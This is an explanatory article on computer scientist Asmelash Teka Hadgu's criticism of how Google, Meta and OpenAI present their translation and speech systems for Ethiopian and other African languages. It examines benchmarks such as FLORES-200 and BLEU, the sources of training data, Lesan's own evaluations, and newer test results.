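# Asmelash Teka Hadgu on big tech's claims about African languages

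## What does Hadgu say the big companies get wrong?

Asmelash Teka Hadgu, a computer scientist from Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, builds translation and speech software for Ethiopian languages. In papers, talks and interviews, he argues that Google, Meta and OpenAI overstate how well their models handle African languages. The dispute is about whether the translations are any good, how to tell, and who should build the software.

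Hadgu came to the subject through free software. As an undergraduate in Tigray, Hadgu worked on a project to translate the operating system Ubuntu, the office suite OpenOffice and the browser Firefox into Amharic and Tigrinya. Open licences made this possible, as Hadgu explained in *Reclaiming Open Science in the Age of AI*, a set of slides for a United Nations conference. Hadgu then did a doctorate at Leibniz University Hannover on machine learning for scholarly communication, crisis communication and languages with little data. In 2019 Hadgu founded the company Lesan, which translates between Amharic, Tigrinya and English. Tesfaye (2020), in *Machine Translation Startup Lesan Is Making Web Content Available in Ethiopian Languages*, names Adam Beaudoin as co-founder. In August 2022 Lesan became a partner of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit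 Gebru had founded the year before. According to DAIR's *Asmelash Teka Hadgu*, Hadgu is a part-time fellow there to develop the partnership, which aims to produce open-source tools for analysing social media in Tigrinya, Tigre and Amharic.

Lesan is a for-profit company that competes directly with Google Translate. In its entry for a start-up competition (MIT Solve, *Lesan*), it reported more than 90,000 users and 12 million translations. *Combating Harmful Hype in Natural Language Processing* (Hadgu, Azunre and Gebru, 2023) is the fullest written version of the argument, and Hadgu's co-authors have stakes too. Paul Azunre founded Khaya, a Ghanaian translation service, and Gebru runs DAIR. They may still be right, since people who sell a rival product often know best where the big one fails, but their test results need more checking than a disinterested party's would.

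### Why Tigrinya is hard for translation software

Tigrinya is a Semitic language of Ethiopia and Eritrea with 7 or 8 million native speakers, who write it in the Ge'ez script. Researchers call it a low-resource language, which MacArthur Foundation's *Building a More Equitable AI Design for Underrepresented Languages* defines as one without enough digital data to train AI systems. The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much data a language has. *Bridging the AI language gap in Africa and beyond* (2023), by the German broadcaster DW, compared Amharic with Dutch, which by DW's count has a similar number of first-language speakers. Dutch appeared almost 700 times as often in Common Crawl, a collection of billions of web pages that AI developers use for training. Hadgu's paper gives Amharic 32 million native speakers, which would make the gap worse. Tigrinya has even less data. Its Wikipedia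 had 217 articles when Hadgu, Aregawi and Beaudoin described their system in *Lesan* (2021).

The scarcest material for translation is parallel text, which is sentences paired with their translations. A translation model learns from many such pairs, adjusting until its output resembles the human version. English and German have millions of pairs, many from institutions that publish in both languages. Tigrinya has few, and *Low-Resource English-Tigrinya MT* (2025) calls the cost of making more prohibitive. Lesan's contributors, mostly students, make pairs by hand. They find trustworthy books and newspapers, digitise and translate them, and match the two versions sentence by sentence.

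Developers also use parallel text to test translation systems. They keep some of it out of training and use it as a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with reference answers for scoring and comparing systems. The usual automatic score for translation is BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a system's output shares with the reference translation. A language with little parallel text is therefore short of both training and test material, so a company can add it to a product and have very little to test whether the product works.

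### What the companies promised

In May 2022 Google added 24 languages to Translate, including Tigrinya, Oromo and Twi, bringing the total to 133. Google said over 300 million people speak the new languages. It called the launch a technical milestone because the model had learned to translate these languages without any translated examples.

Caswell and Bapna (2022), in *Unlocking Zero-Resource Machine Translation to Support New Languages in Google Translate*, explained how this works. Google trained one very large model on text in 1,138 languages. For 112 of the better-supplied languages, it had parallel text, which taught the model to translate. For the rest it had only ordinary text, so software deleted random pieces of each sentence and the model learned to predict them. The researchers used the same tags to mark the output language in both exercises. A tag for French therefore came to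 mean, roughly, "write fluent French close in meaning to this input", whether the input was broken French or intact English. The model then generated artificial parallel text. The researchers filtered this text by translating sentences into another language and back and comparing the results with the originals, then trained the model further on what was left.

Meta followed in July 2022 with NLLB-200, from a project called "No Language Left Behind". Its blog post, which Hadgu and colleagues quote, described "a single AI model" that "translates 200 different languages with state-of-the-art results". Meta said that widely used tools covered fewer than 25 African languages, many of them poorly, while "NLLB-200 supports 55 African languages with high-quality results". It also said the model improved on recent systems by more than 70 percent for some African and Indian languages.

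That November Google went further. In *3 ways AI is scaling helpful technologies worldwide*, Jeff Dean (2022), who led Google's research division, announced the 1,000 Languages Initiative, "an ambitious commitment to build an AI model" for the 1,000 most spoken languages. The announcement gave no deadline, but Dean called the project "a many years undertaking" and acknowledged that some might say "moonshot".

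In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio in nearly a hundred languages, and claimed near-human accuracy only for English. Its developer documentation later listed only the languages in which Whisper got fewer than about half the words wrong, a list that excluded Amharic and Tigrinya. OpenAI was bolder about GPT-4 in March 2023, reporting that the model scored higher on a multiple-choice exam in 24 of 26 languages than its predecessor had in English, and giving Swahili as one of its low-resource examples. OpenAI had machine-translated the exam questions into those languages.

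By 2026 Google Translate supported almost 250 languages, about a quarter of Google's goal of 1,000, according to Yao's *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (2026). Google added 110 languages in June 2024, about a quarter of them African, as Caswell reported in *110 new languages are coming to Google Translate* (2024). By then Google had changed its wording from "an AI model" to "AI models" for the 1,000 languages. Its progress is slightly less than the total suggests, because the goal is to support the 1,000 most spoken languages, and some of those added, such as Manx with a few thousand speakers, cannot be among them. Yao also writes that Translate supports 95 percent of the world's population. That percentage includes every Tigrinya speaker because the menu has a Tigrinya option, regardless of how well it works.

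Speech is further behind. In *Universal Speech Model (USM)*, Zhang and Qin (2023) called Google's speech model "a critical first step" towards the 1,000 languages. In *The Gemini app's mic just got a major upgrade for multilingual users*, Gangwar (2026) reported that voice input in Google's Gemini chatbot app covered just over 70 languages in June 2026. Google (2026) announced that live speech translation in its video calls reached 63 in October. There is no combined total. Google Research's *More languages. Fewer barriers* refers readers to each product's help pages and restates the goal as 1,000 languages "and ideally thousands more".

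Google has meanwhile put money into addressing the underlying shortage of data. It worked with African universities to build WAXAL, an open collection of recorded speech. WAXAL held more than 11,000 hours in 21 languages at its launch in February 2026, according to TechCabal's *How Google wants to teach AI Africa's 2,000 languages*, and it has grown since. In *Ethio-ASR*, a paper from March 2026, researchers trained speech recognisers on WAXAL recordings of five Ethiopian languages, including Tigrinya. Their best model averaged about 30 errors per 100 words. That is far from a finished product, but anyone can use the data, including local companies.

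AI companies are still making new promises about language. In September 2026, 60 organisations, including frontier AI labs, set a five-year goal of helping more than 3 billion people use AI in their own language (Gates Foundation, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*, 2026). The same month, Manyika wrote in *AI for everyone in every language* (2026) that Google was moving past text translation towards models that understand languages "exactly as they are expressed".

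### Hadgu's four claims

Hadgu's objections, scattered over several years of papers and interviews, come to four claims.

**Announcements overstate quality.** Hadgu and colleagues write that the way the companies present results "deceptively inflates public perception" of their models. One of their two examples is Google's post of May 2022. They point out that Google celebrates zero-resource translation in the headline and dwells on the importance of neglected languages in the body. Google mentions only at the end, "in passing" as they put it, that quality "still lags far behind" that of the languages Translate already served well.

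They are right that the sentence is in the closing notes but unfair about its emphasis, since Caswell and Bapna open it with "Most importantly, we want to stress" and go on to warn that the models will make mistakes. Hadgu would have had a stronger case if the paper had quoted the middle of the post, where the Google researchers call the translations "high quality" based on BLEU scores between 10 and 40. They could compute those scores only for the few languages that had human-translated test sets. For the others, they devised a score based on translating a sentence into the language and back, and concluded from it that "several hundred languages are reaching high translation quality". This is weak evidence, because if the model misuses a Tigrinya word in the same way in both directions, the English comes back intact and the score stays high, even though the translation would mislead a Tigrinya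 reader. Someone who stopped reading at that point would have a very different idea of the product from someone who reached the closing notes.

The shorter post for ordinary users contained even less warning. In it, Google wrote that the technology "isn't perfect" and promised to keep working towards the standard of its Spanish and German.

The paper also overstates its case when it says that such publicity misleads people into believing that Google and Meta "have solved machine translation with one model for every language". Google had written nearly the opposite, and the paper offers no evidence of what the public came to believe. Meta's claim of "high-quality results" for a specific number of African languages is a much better target for criticism.

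**Evaluation does not test what speakers need.** A model can do well on a benchmark and still fail its users if the benchmark leaves out what they talk about. Hadgu and colleagues make this complaint about FLORES-200, the benchmark Meta built and used to report NLLB-200's results. In their sample, the names to translate included Trafalgar Square and Harvard Law School, but almost none were from Ethiopia or Eritrea. They add that people mostly use translation for everyday speech, which differs from news or encyclopedia prose.

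**Hadgu says that one model for all languages is the wrong design.** In a 2023 interview with the magazine Rest of World, Hadgu rejected the idea that "you create just one model that solves these problems" and argued that technical skill combined with a connection to the community gets further (Keenan, 2023, *This AI Startup Is Better At Translating Ethiopian Languages Than Google*). The same month, Hadgu gave DW a separate reason, which is that Lesan knows the limits of a model it built from small, carefully chosen data, whereas the one huge model Microsoft or Google tends to build for every language is "almost impossible to audit".

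Hadgu's argument about quality is that text scraped from the web doesn't represent all speakers. If Lesan had relied on scraping, he told the MacArthur Foundation, which funds DAIR, "we would miss the full range of populations in Tigray". So the company pays speakers for their knowledge of dialects and gathers colloquial speech that nobody has put online. Google's researchers start from the same shortage but conclude that a language with almost no parallel text most needs help from neighbouring languages with more data, which only a shared model can provide. Which side is right depends on how much good data a small team can make by hand and how much a shared model carries over to a language like Tigrinya, both of which have to be measured.

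I would put less weight on the argument about auditing.

Hadgu, Azunre and Gebru were able to inspect the training data for NLLB-200, a single model for 200 languages, because Meta had published links to the data. Secrecy prevents outsiders from doing the same with Google Translate at least as much as size does. Hadgu and his associates do not object to every system that covers several languages. Lesan belongs to the Huniki Federation, a group of African developers who each build models for their own country's languages, and the federation plans to push for a broader system covering many of those languages.

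**The claims hurt speakers and local developers.** Speakers get what Hadgu and colleagues call "subpar products that are advertised as high quality". Local companies lose funding because investors and donors conclude that a large company has already solved the problem. In the United Nations slides, Hadgu also objects to how big technology companies use the word "open", calling it "a powerful marketing weapon" in their hands.

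The four claims do not apply equally to all the companies. The detailed written critique is aimed at Meta. The 2023 paper examines the data and output of NLLB-200, and apart from a few sentences on the May 2022 post, it mentions Google mainly as a point of comparison. Meta is also the only company Hadgu named as a source of hype in the abstract of a March 2023 talk at the University of Cambridge, *Navigating the AI Hype*. A 2025 article discusses OpenAI's Whisper. The remarks on Google's single model and on ChatGPT, which Hadgu called broken or useless for languages with little text online, come mostly from interviews in July 2023 and concern the products of that time.

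Hadgu does not comment directly on the 1,000 Languages Initiative in the 2023 paper, the DW interview, Keenan's report of the Rest of World interview or the United Nations slides. His distrust of single models and large round numbers suggests he might criticize it, but that is an inference.

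## How can an evaluation hide a bad translation system?

When Meta announced NLLB-200, Meta AI wrote that "extensive evaluations" had validated its quality in each of the 200 languages. Most of that evidence was automatic scores on Meta's own benchmark, FLORES-200. For a 2023 paper, Hadgu, Azunre and Gebru looked for what the scores might have missed. In an analysis they call preliminary, they inspected Meta's training and test sentences in Amharic, Tigrinya and Afaan Oromo, and scored translations to and from Twi, a language with about 9 million speakers in Ghana.

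### What BLEU rewards

For each length *n* from one to four words, BLEU takes *p*ₙ, the share of the output's word sequences of that length that also occur in the reference translation. The score combines the four shares:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \min\left(1,\, e^{1-r/c}\right)$$

The exponential part is the geometric mean of the four shares. BP is a penalty for output that is too short, where *r* is the number of words in the reference and *c* is the number in the output. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

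Suppose the reference translation is "the clinic opens at eight on Monday morning" and a system writes "the clinic opens at nine on Monday morning". Seven of its eight words match, as do five of its seven two-word sequences, three of its six three-word sequences and one of its five four-word sequences. Multiplying these shares gives 7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 1/5 = 1/16, whose fourth root is 1/2. The sentences are the same length, so there is no length penalty and the BLEU score is 50, even though a patient relying on the translation would arrive an hour late. Another system correctly writes "the health centre opens Monday at 8 a.m.". It shares no two-word sequence with the reference, so it scores zero, or slightly more in software that replaces zeros with small values.

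Now suppose the first system is Google Translate, and the translator produced the reference by running the original through it and changing "nine" to "eight". Google gets 50 for a wrong translation because the reference kept the rest of Google's wording. At their own companies, Hadgu and colleagues hired translators to write references from scratch and found them editing Google's output instead.

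### How Meta made FLORES-200

Meta's translators also copied from translation engines. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (Goyal, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes how Meta built the first version of the benchmark, which included Amharic and Oromo. Staff picked 3,001 sentences from English-language news, children's books and travel guides on Wikipedia's sister sites, and professional translators put them into the other languages. Meta forbade the translators to use translation engines, but copying from engines was the most significant problem its automatic checks found.

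To catch copying, the researchers compared each human translation with the public engines' output. They used spBLEU, a version of BLEU that counts pieces of words, so it also works for languages written without spaces between words. If one engine supported the language, they treated any sentence that scored above 50 against its output as a copy. If two did, the score also had to be more than 20 points higher than the score against the other engine. They sent a language back for retranslation when more than 10 percent of its sentences failed. A language could therefore pass with almost a tenth of its sentences flagged, and a translator who changed one word in eight, as in the clinic example, might not set off the check.

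Meta's researchers accept that using edited machine output as the reference translation can distort results. In *No Language Left Behind*, Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues (2022) wrote that Google outscored NLLB-200 when translating from English into several languages with plenty of data because professional translators usually start from machine output and edit it, which gives the heavily used Google Translate an advantage.

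Hadgu and colleagues suspect that the Amharic sentences in FLORES-200 have this fault, but their evidence is weak. They put five of the Amharic sentences into Google Translate, and the English output matched the benchmark's English word for word. They think it highly unlikely that annotators would have chosen exactly the same wording. But the annotators didn't write the English, which is the original text. Translators wrote the Amharic from it, so the question is how Google Translate recovered the original so exactly.

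If a translator had used Google Translate, that would explain the matches, since Amharic from Google's system may well translate back into the same English. Or Google's model may have seen the sentences in training. The English was on the open web, and Meta publishes the translations of about two-thirds of the benchmark. *ChatGPT MT* (2023) tested OpenAI's models only on translation out of English because the models had probably trained on the English sentences. Some matches may also be luck. One of the five sentences is mostly a list of sports, which leaves little choice of words.

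A better test would translate the English into Amharic with the 2021 version of Google Translate and compare the result with the benchmark. Goyal and colleagues did roughly this. Hadgu and colleagues give no figure for how much of the benchmark matches.

The suspicion is weaker still for Tigrinya, which Meta added to the benchmark in FLORES-200. Google Translate began offering Tigrinya in May 2022, only two months before Meta published, and Meta took 119 days on average to finish each language. Meta's Tigrinya translators could hardly have relied on Google, though they may have used another service.

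The benchmark's sentences were chosen in English, regardless of who wrote the Amharic versions. Goyal and colleagues report that the ten staff who picked them came from East Asia, South Asia, Southern Europe, Latin America and North America. Meta AI recommended the benchmark for judging translations of health pamphlets, but just over half of its sentences are about travel and only 67 are about health.

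The shortage of Ethiopian and Eritrean names matters because many Tigrinya names are also ordinary words. Tesfay, for example, is a man's name that means "my hope". A system that wrongly translates the name as "my hope" loses no points if the name never appears in the test.

The benchmark's translations are uneven in quality. For *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers to check the first 50 sentences in four languages of FLORES+, the current version of the benchmark. The Asante Twi reader judged 27 correct and found no critical errors. Meta requires a quality score of at least 90 percent but did not explain how to compute it, so Taguchi and colleagues tried two formulas, which gave Asante Twi 70 and 94 percent. In Jinghpaw, a language of Myanmar, only one of the 50 sentences was judged correct. These figures are rough because only one reader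 checked each language, but reference translations that are wrong about half the time or more are a poor standard for judging any system.

### The test on everyday Twi

Hadgu and colleagues scored translations only to and from Twi, using one test set of everyday speech from Azunre's own crowdsourced data and another of news stories. They compared Google Translate, Azunre's system Khaya and a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, chosen because it is about the size of Google's compressed models. Hadgu and colleagues tried both of NLLB-200's codes for Twi, "ak" and "tw", which they match to the Asante and Akuapem dialects.

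| BLEU | Khaya | Google | NLLB-200 "ak" | NLLB-200 "tw" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Twi, everyday speech | 15.2 | 15.6 | 1.71 | 8.12 |
| English to Twi, news | 8.47 | 8.62 | 6.10 | 7.02 |
| Twi to English, everyday speech | 29.7 | 28.0 | 6.90 | 2.95 |
| Twi to English, news | 8.30 | 18.4 | 10.3 | 8.38 |

NLLB-200's results are the paper's best evidence that the choice of test can hide a failure. The system did badly on everyday speech with both the Asante and Akuapem codes. Dialect does not explain this, because the everyday sentences are mostly Asante, yet the Asante code did much worse than the Akuapem one when translating into Twi. On news into Twi, all the systems scored between 6 and 9. Anyone who had tested only on news would have concluded that the systems were about equally poor and missed NLLB-200's failure on everyday speech.

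The results are much less favorable to Khaya than the paper's conclusion suggests. Google beat Khaya in three of the four comparisons, narrowly in two and by ten points on translating news into English, where even NLLB-200 beat Khaya. Khaya won only on translating everyday speech into English, and that test came from Azunre's own data. Khaya's developers may have trained on similar sentences. Meta may have too, since it lists Azunre's English–Twi data among its training sets. If it did, NLLB-200's low scores would be harder to excuse.

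The full NLLB-200 has 54.5 billion parameters, about 90 times as many as the version in this test, and Meta's announcement was about the full model. Hadgu and colleagues also didn't score any Tigrinya, Amharic or Oromo output. Their test showed that a small NLLB-200 was bad at everyday Twi, but it didn't measure the quality of Meta's Tigrinya translation.

Taguchi and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Jinghpaw. A version of NLLB-200 with 1.3 billion parameters scored 13.95 on the benchmark when translating into English, but only 2.29 on recorded folktales and other stories. On dialogues from a language textbook it scored 16.66, higher than on the benchmark. The researchers then trained the model further on 3,151 example sentences from a dictionary. Its score on the dialogues rose to 24.57, while its benchmark score fell to 10.90. A developer who relied on the benchmark would have rejected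 the model that was better at translating dialogue.

### What was in the training text

A test will also miss faults that it shares with the training text. Much of NLLB-200's training material was mined parallel text, which software assembled by matching sentences from web pages. Hadgu and colleagues examined about 16 million Amharic sentences that Meta had paired with English. Of these, 7,946,698 (49 percent) included the address of the page they came from. Eight websites supplied 1,577,139 of the sentences with an address, which is 19.84 percent of that group and about a tenth of the total.

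The authors say that none of the eight sites has Amharic written by people, and they infer that the text comes from systems such as Google Translate. They did not prove this, but they are very probably right. One web address they print, from a Turkish news site, contains an Amharic headline that means roughly "President Imamog will have historic buildings like lions".

Meta's filters were unlikely to catch machine translations. Costa-jussà and colleagues describe discarding pairs whose two sides differed too much in meaning or length, or were in the wrong language. A machine translation of an English page passes all these checks because it is in Amharic and means roughly the same as the English.

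Machine-made text is not always bad for training. Meta deliberately produced a great deal of it through backtranslation. In this method, a model translates human-written Amharic into English, and the new model learns to turn that imperfect English back into the original Amharic, so it learns to write real Amharic. On the eight websites, the Amharic itself is machine-made, so a model trained on it learns to write Amharic the way an older translation system did. If some of the Amharic references also began as Google's output, this imitation would raise the model's score. Nobody has measured whether this happened, and Hadgu and colleagues did not train a model without the suspect pages to see how much harm they do.

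Sentences in the wrong language were a smaller problem. Lesan's language identifier and a manual check of a random sample showed that 1.2 percent of the Amharic collection, 2 percent of the Tigrinya and 3.2 percent of the Afaan Oromo was in another language. Most of the misplaced sentences in the Amharic collection, about 134,000, were Tigrinya, which is a real loss for a language whose own collection had only 1.4 million sentences.

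Meta knew that its language identifier struggled on web text. The identifier was almost perfect on FLORES-200 sentences for Tigrinya and most other languages. Meta's researchers then built a harder test from web sentences in languages where an earlier version had done poorly. On this test, the identifier scored 32 for Twi, where 100 means no missed sentences and no false alarms.

Other researchers have had mixed experiences with the mined text. Taguchi and colleagues started with about a million Jinghpaw–English pairs and had 121,081 left after removing duplicates and pairs whose two sides differed greatly in length. *Low-Resource English-Tigrinya MT* describes the English–Tigrinya data from Meta's project as carefully curated by native speakers and linguists. That description is hard to reconcile with the data card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, which describes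 the public collection as built from Meta's records of its mined text.

Nobody outside Meta can easily trace the other half of the Amharic sentences because their addresses are missing, which lends some support to Hadgu's remark to DW about auditing giant models.

### Did Meta train on a test set?

In the United Nations slides, Hadgu also makes the more serious charge that an evaluation set ended up as training data. The set is HornMT, a benchmark that Hadgu and two colleagues published for Oromo, Amharic, Tigrinya, Somali and Afar. A model trained on a benchmark can score well on it by reproducing memorized translations.

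The charge is correct. An appendix to Costa-jussà and colleagues' paper lists HornMT, with ten pairings of five languages, among the main datasets used to train NLLB-200. The same entry cites Hadgu's 2021 paper on Lesan, so the slides' further claim that HornMT went uncited is wrong.

This makes HornMT an unfair test of NLLB-200 and of any model built on it, but did not inflate Meta's headline results, which came from the FLORES benchmarks. Unlike English, Tigrinya has very few test sets, and HornMT was one made by people from the region.

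### Meta's case for its evaluation

Meta used human evaluation as well as automatic scores because, according to Costa-jussà and colleagues, developers cannot tell from automatic scores whether a system is good enough to release. The evaluators used XSTS, a method from *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) in which people rate how well a translation preserves the meaning. They also rated a calibration set, which lets the researchers correct for strict and lenient raters and compare languages.

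This is a good method, and Hadgu and colleagues should have discussed it. But Meta applied it to only 51 of more than 40,000 translation directions. For the others, the "extensive evaluations" in the announcement were automatic.

Meta also tested whether its models could translate text unlike Wikipedia's. It commissioned translations of 3,000 sentences each from news, talks, informal chat and health material in six languages, two of which, Wolof and Dyula, are African. So Meta's researchers had thought of the objection about everyday speech, but they did not create such a test for Tigrinya, Amharic, Oromo or Twi.

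The best-known number in the announcement is an average improvement of 44 percent over earlier systems. Meta AI computed it on the older FLORES-101 benchmark, which contains neither Tigrinya nor Twi. The figure is also relative, so a system whose BLEU score rises from 5 to 7.2 has improved by 44 percent but may still be useless.

A comparison with Google in the paper's appendix is more informative. For low-resource languages, NLLB-200 scored well above Google when translating into English, with an average spBLEU of 41.3 against 35.9. It scored lower than Google, 30.3 against 32.3, when translating from English, which is what a Tigrinya speaker needs in order to read an English web page.

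In 2024, Nature published a version of the work as *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages*. The abstract keeps the 44 percent figure and describes the benchmark, XSTS and a toxicity detector as tools the team created to evaluate its model.

### Newer tests and their faults

Researchers have since made better tests for Ethiopian languages, but have found new problems. *Low-Resource English-Tigrinya MT* reports that the public test collection its researchers first used was noisy, partly because software had aligned the sentences. Their model also sometimes confused Tigrinya with Amharic, which uses the same script. They eventually built their own benchmark.

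In *AmharicStoryQA*, Azime, Angamo and colleagues (2026) wrote questions in Amharic and English about folktales from nine regions of Ethiopia. They tested seven open language models, all weaker than the best models of 2026. Google's Gemma models answered more than 80 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly in Amharic. The others scored between 20 and 35 percent, about what guessing among four options would give, although they did well in English. A good English score therefore did not show whether a model could follow a story in Amharic.

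Azime and colleagues checked their translators' work with SSA-COMET, an automatic metric for African languages, and inspected by hand every translation that scored below 0.65. They found a few real mistakes, but many of the other translations were fine and the metric had scored them too low.

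## Do systems built for one language work better than general models?

Better tests would not settle who should build the software. Hadgu's answer is Lesan, which covers three languages rather than one but is still far narrower than a model for 200.

### How Lesan gets its training text

In their 2021 paper on Lesan, Hadgu and colleagues explain that much of their parallel text came from printed books and magazines that exist in more than one language, supplied by media companies, libraries and archives. To turn the scanned pages into text, the team built its own optical character recognition software for the Ge'ez script. Gaim and Park (2025), in *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya*, count 249 characters in Tigrinya's version of the script, each standing for a consonant and a vowel together. Lesan's team then corrected the characters and words that the software had misread.

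The team added text from blogs and from news, religious and legal websites, removed duplicates and checked the language. The next step is alignment, which means matching sentences in one version with their translations in the other. Software proposes likely pairs, then two translation models, one for each direction, score each pair by how well they can predict each sentence from the other. Doing this with web pages is called mining. Meta also used mining, but Lesan chooses its sources first.

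Lesan uses the pairs to train a Transformer, a type of neural network with two parts. The first processes the whole source sentence and relates each word to all the others. The second produces the translation one piece at a time, based on the source and the pieces already produced. Finally, Lesan uses backtranslation, as Meta did, to make more use of text that exists in only one language.

Apart from the character recognition, hardly any of this is specific to Ethiopian languages. NLLB-200 is also a Transformer. If Lesan translates better than the big companies' systems, its data is the most likely reason.

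### Lesan's test of its own system

Hadgu and colleagues tested Lesan in 2021 with human evaluation. They asked experts to pick 20 news stories of one or two paragraphs on subjects from politics to sport. The experts then rated the systems' translations without knowing which system had produced which. The scale ran from 0, for a translation that makes no sense given the source, to 4, for one that is accurate and fluent. A 2 meant minor problems that changing a word or two would fix. These are the average ratings for sentences:

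| Direction | Lesan | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic to English | 2.68 | 2.58 | 2.13 |
| English to Amharic | 3.25 | 2.98 | 2.57 |
| Tigrinya to English | 2.78 | not tested | 2.01 |
| English to Tigrinya | 2.33 | not tested | 2.32 |
| Tigrinya to Amharic | 1.94 | not tested | 1.60 |
| Amharic to Tigrinya | 1.94 | not tested | 1.92 |

Ratings for whole stories follow the same order. A fourth system, from the Russian company Yandex, handled only Amharic and English in this test and scored below 0.3.

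The abstract of the published version says that Lesan outperforms systems "such as Google Translate and Microsoft Translator across all six pairs". The comparison with Google covers only two of the six pairs because Google Translate did not yet offer Tigrinya, but the abstract gives the impression that Lesan had beaten Google at Tigrinya.

Lesan has the highest average in every row, though it ties with Microsoft from English into Tigrinya, and some of its leads are too small to mean anything. From Amharic into English, it leads Google by only a tenth of a point. The ratings typically varied by about half a point around their average, so with only 20 stories, chance could easily produce a gap that small. Lesan's lead from Tigrinya into English is much more convincing.

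The test is stronger because the ratings were blind and the experts chose the stories. But Lesan ran the test and did not report how many experts took part. Lesan also tested only news, although Hadgu later faulted Meta's benchmark for neglecting everyday speech.

A year earlier, for *Evaluating Amharic Machine Translation* (2020), the same team of Hadgu, Beaudoin and Aregawi had collected 2,912 sentence pairs from a wider range of sources: news, Wikipedia, Twitter and conversation. They recruited translators through a Telegram group and screened them with sample tasks. Google Translate scored 23.2 BLEU from Amharic into English but only 9.6 from English into Amharic. Its worst score was 4.8, on English conversation, compared with 13.7 on news headlines. The low score on conversation supports Hadgu's point about everyday speech, but Google's scores into English show that a general service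 could already be useful in one direction.

The gap between translation directions is harder to interpret. One Amharic word can express what takes several words in English, and BLEU counts the whole word as wrong if only its ending is wrong. In the 2021 test, human raters preferred Google's translations into Amharic to its translations into English. The two tests used different texts, and Google may have improved between them, but the reversal is a reason not to treat 9.6 as a measure of how bad the Amharic was.

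Hadgu worked with Abdelkadir and Abadi on a 2023 study, *Error Analysis of Tigrinya English Machine Translation Systems*, which Gaim and Park cite as confirming that mistranslation and omission were still frequent. *TIGQA* (2024), a project to build a set of Tigrinya questions and answers, found that the same two errors were the most common in the three public translation systems it tested. The systems often kept the main idea of a sentence but dropped the supporting clauses, and some left out whole sentences. A reader who knows only one of the two languages can't notice what is missing.

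### Speech software that makes things up

Hadgu has also argued against general models for speech recognition. In the 2025 Scientific American article *Replacing Federal Workers with Chatbots Would Be a Dystopian Nightmare*, Hadgu and Gebru argued that OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper shows what goes wrong when a company builds "one model for everything". Whisper both matches sounds to text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. OpenAI trained it on a huge, messy collection of recordings whose transcripts did not line up precisely with the audio. Hadgu and Gebru argue that Whisper may therefore favour fluency over accuracy. When one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added that "he killed a number of people". Older recognisers misspelled words, which alerted readers to errors, but an invented sentence in good English has no such visible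 sign.

The examples come from *Careless Whisper* (2024), by Koenecke and colleagues, who used the system to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these invented passages, 38 percent were harmful, for example because they described violence or implied false authority. That is roughly 130 clips with invented text, about 50 of them harmful.

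Inventing text one percent of the time is tolerable when transcribing a podcast but too often for a hospital. The rate also depends on the recording. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that Koenecke and colleagues found more invented text where there were long pauses. It also cites an experiment in which a later version of Whisper produced text for 40.3 percent of clips containing no speech.

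This is good evidence that Whisper invents text, but weaker evidence that generality is the cause. Whisper is already specialised for speech. Lesan's Transformer also does both jobs that Hadgu and Gebru object to, since it translates the source and predicts the next piece of text from what it has written. That leaves the messy training data as the more plausible cause, which would fit Hadgu's case for careful collection. The fault also seems partly fixable. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) describes a modified Whisper that invents over 80 percent less text on clips without speech, with no loss of accuracy on speech. The paper also suggests that reviewers can recognise and remove most of the text invented over real speech, though this only helps where someone reviews the transcripts.

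All this evidence about speech concerns English. For Tigrinya, ordinary errors are the more pressing problem. Even the *Ethio-ASR* recognisers, trained specifically for Ethiopian languages, make many of them.

### What general models can do now

Hadgu's criticism of ChatGPT dates from 2023. The best recent evidence comes from *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested translation services and chatbot models on 2,100 sentences, mostly about medicine and COVID-19, in 36 languages, including Amharic and both Ethiopian and Eritrean Tigrinya. The scores below are chrF++, which resembles BLEU but also gives credit for matching parts of words. The researchers considered a translation usable if it scored at least 45 on chrF++ and 30 on BLEU.

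| chrF++, 2026 | Google Translate | Microsoft | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian Tigrinya to English | 53.7 | 51.2 | 36.6 | 56.8 | 56.2 | 47.8 |
| Amharic to English | 61.0 | 57.5 | 51.4 | 60.7 | 61.1 | 56.1 |
| English to Amharic | 35.8 | 35.8 | 23.5 | 31.5 | 32.6 | 27.6 |

OpenAI's score for translating Tigrinya into English rose by 20 points between GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 and Gemini now beat Google Translate and Microsoft at this task, although they were not built specifically for translation. The results of a small human evaluation are consistent with this. Four people compared English translations of 168 Eritrean Tigrinya sentences with reference versions. Gemini's average passed the mark the researchers had set for usable translations, but Microsoft's result was too close to that mark to tell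 whether it passed.

Google Translate was the best system for translating into both varieties of Tigrinya, but it did not reach the usable level. Gemini and Claude failed so often, for example by returning blank output or text in the wrong language, that Bansal and colleagues did not count them as supporting translation into Tigrinya. No system was usable for translation into Amharic either. The researchers checked their thresholds only on translations into English, so the threshold of 45 may be too strict for languages with long, heavily inflected words. But Gemini's and Claude's failures to produce Tigrinya don't depend on that threshold.

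These results probably understate what the companies' best models can do. The researchers tested small, cheap Gemini and Claude models and switched off GPT-5.4's step-by-step reasoning, and all three companies have since released stronger models. On the other hand, the test sentences have been public since 2020, and the models may have been trained on them.

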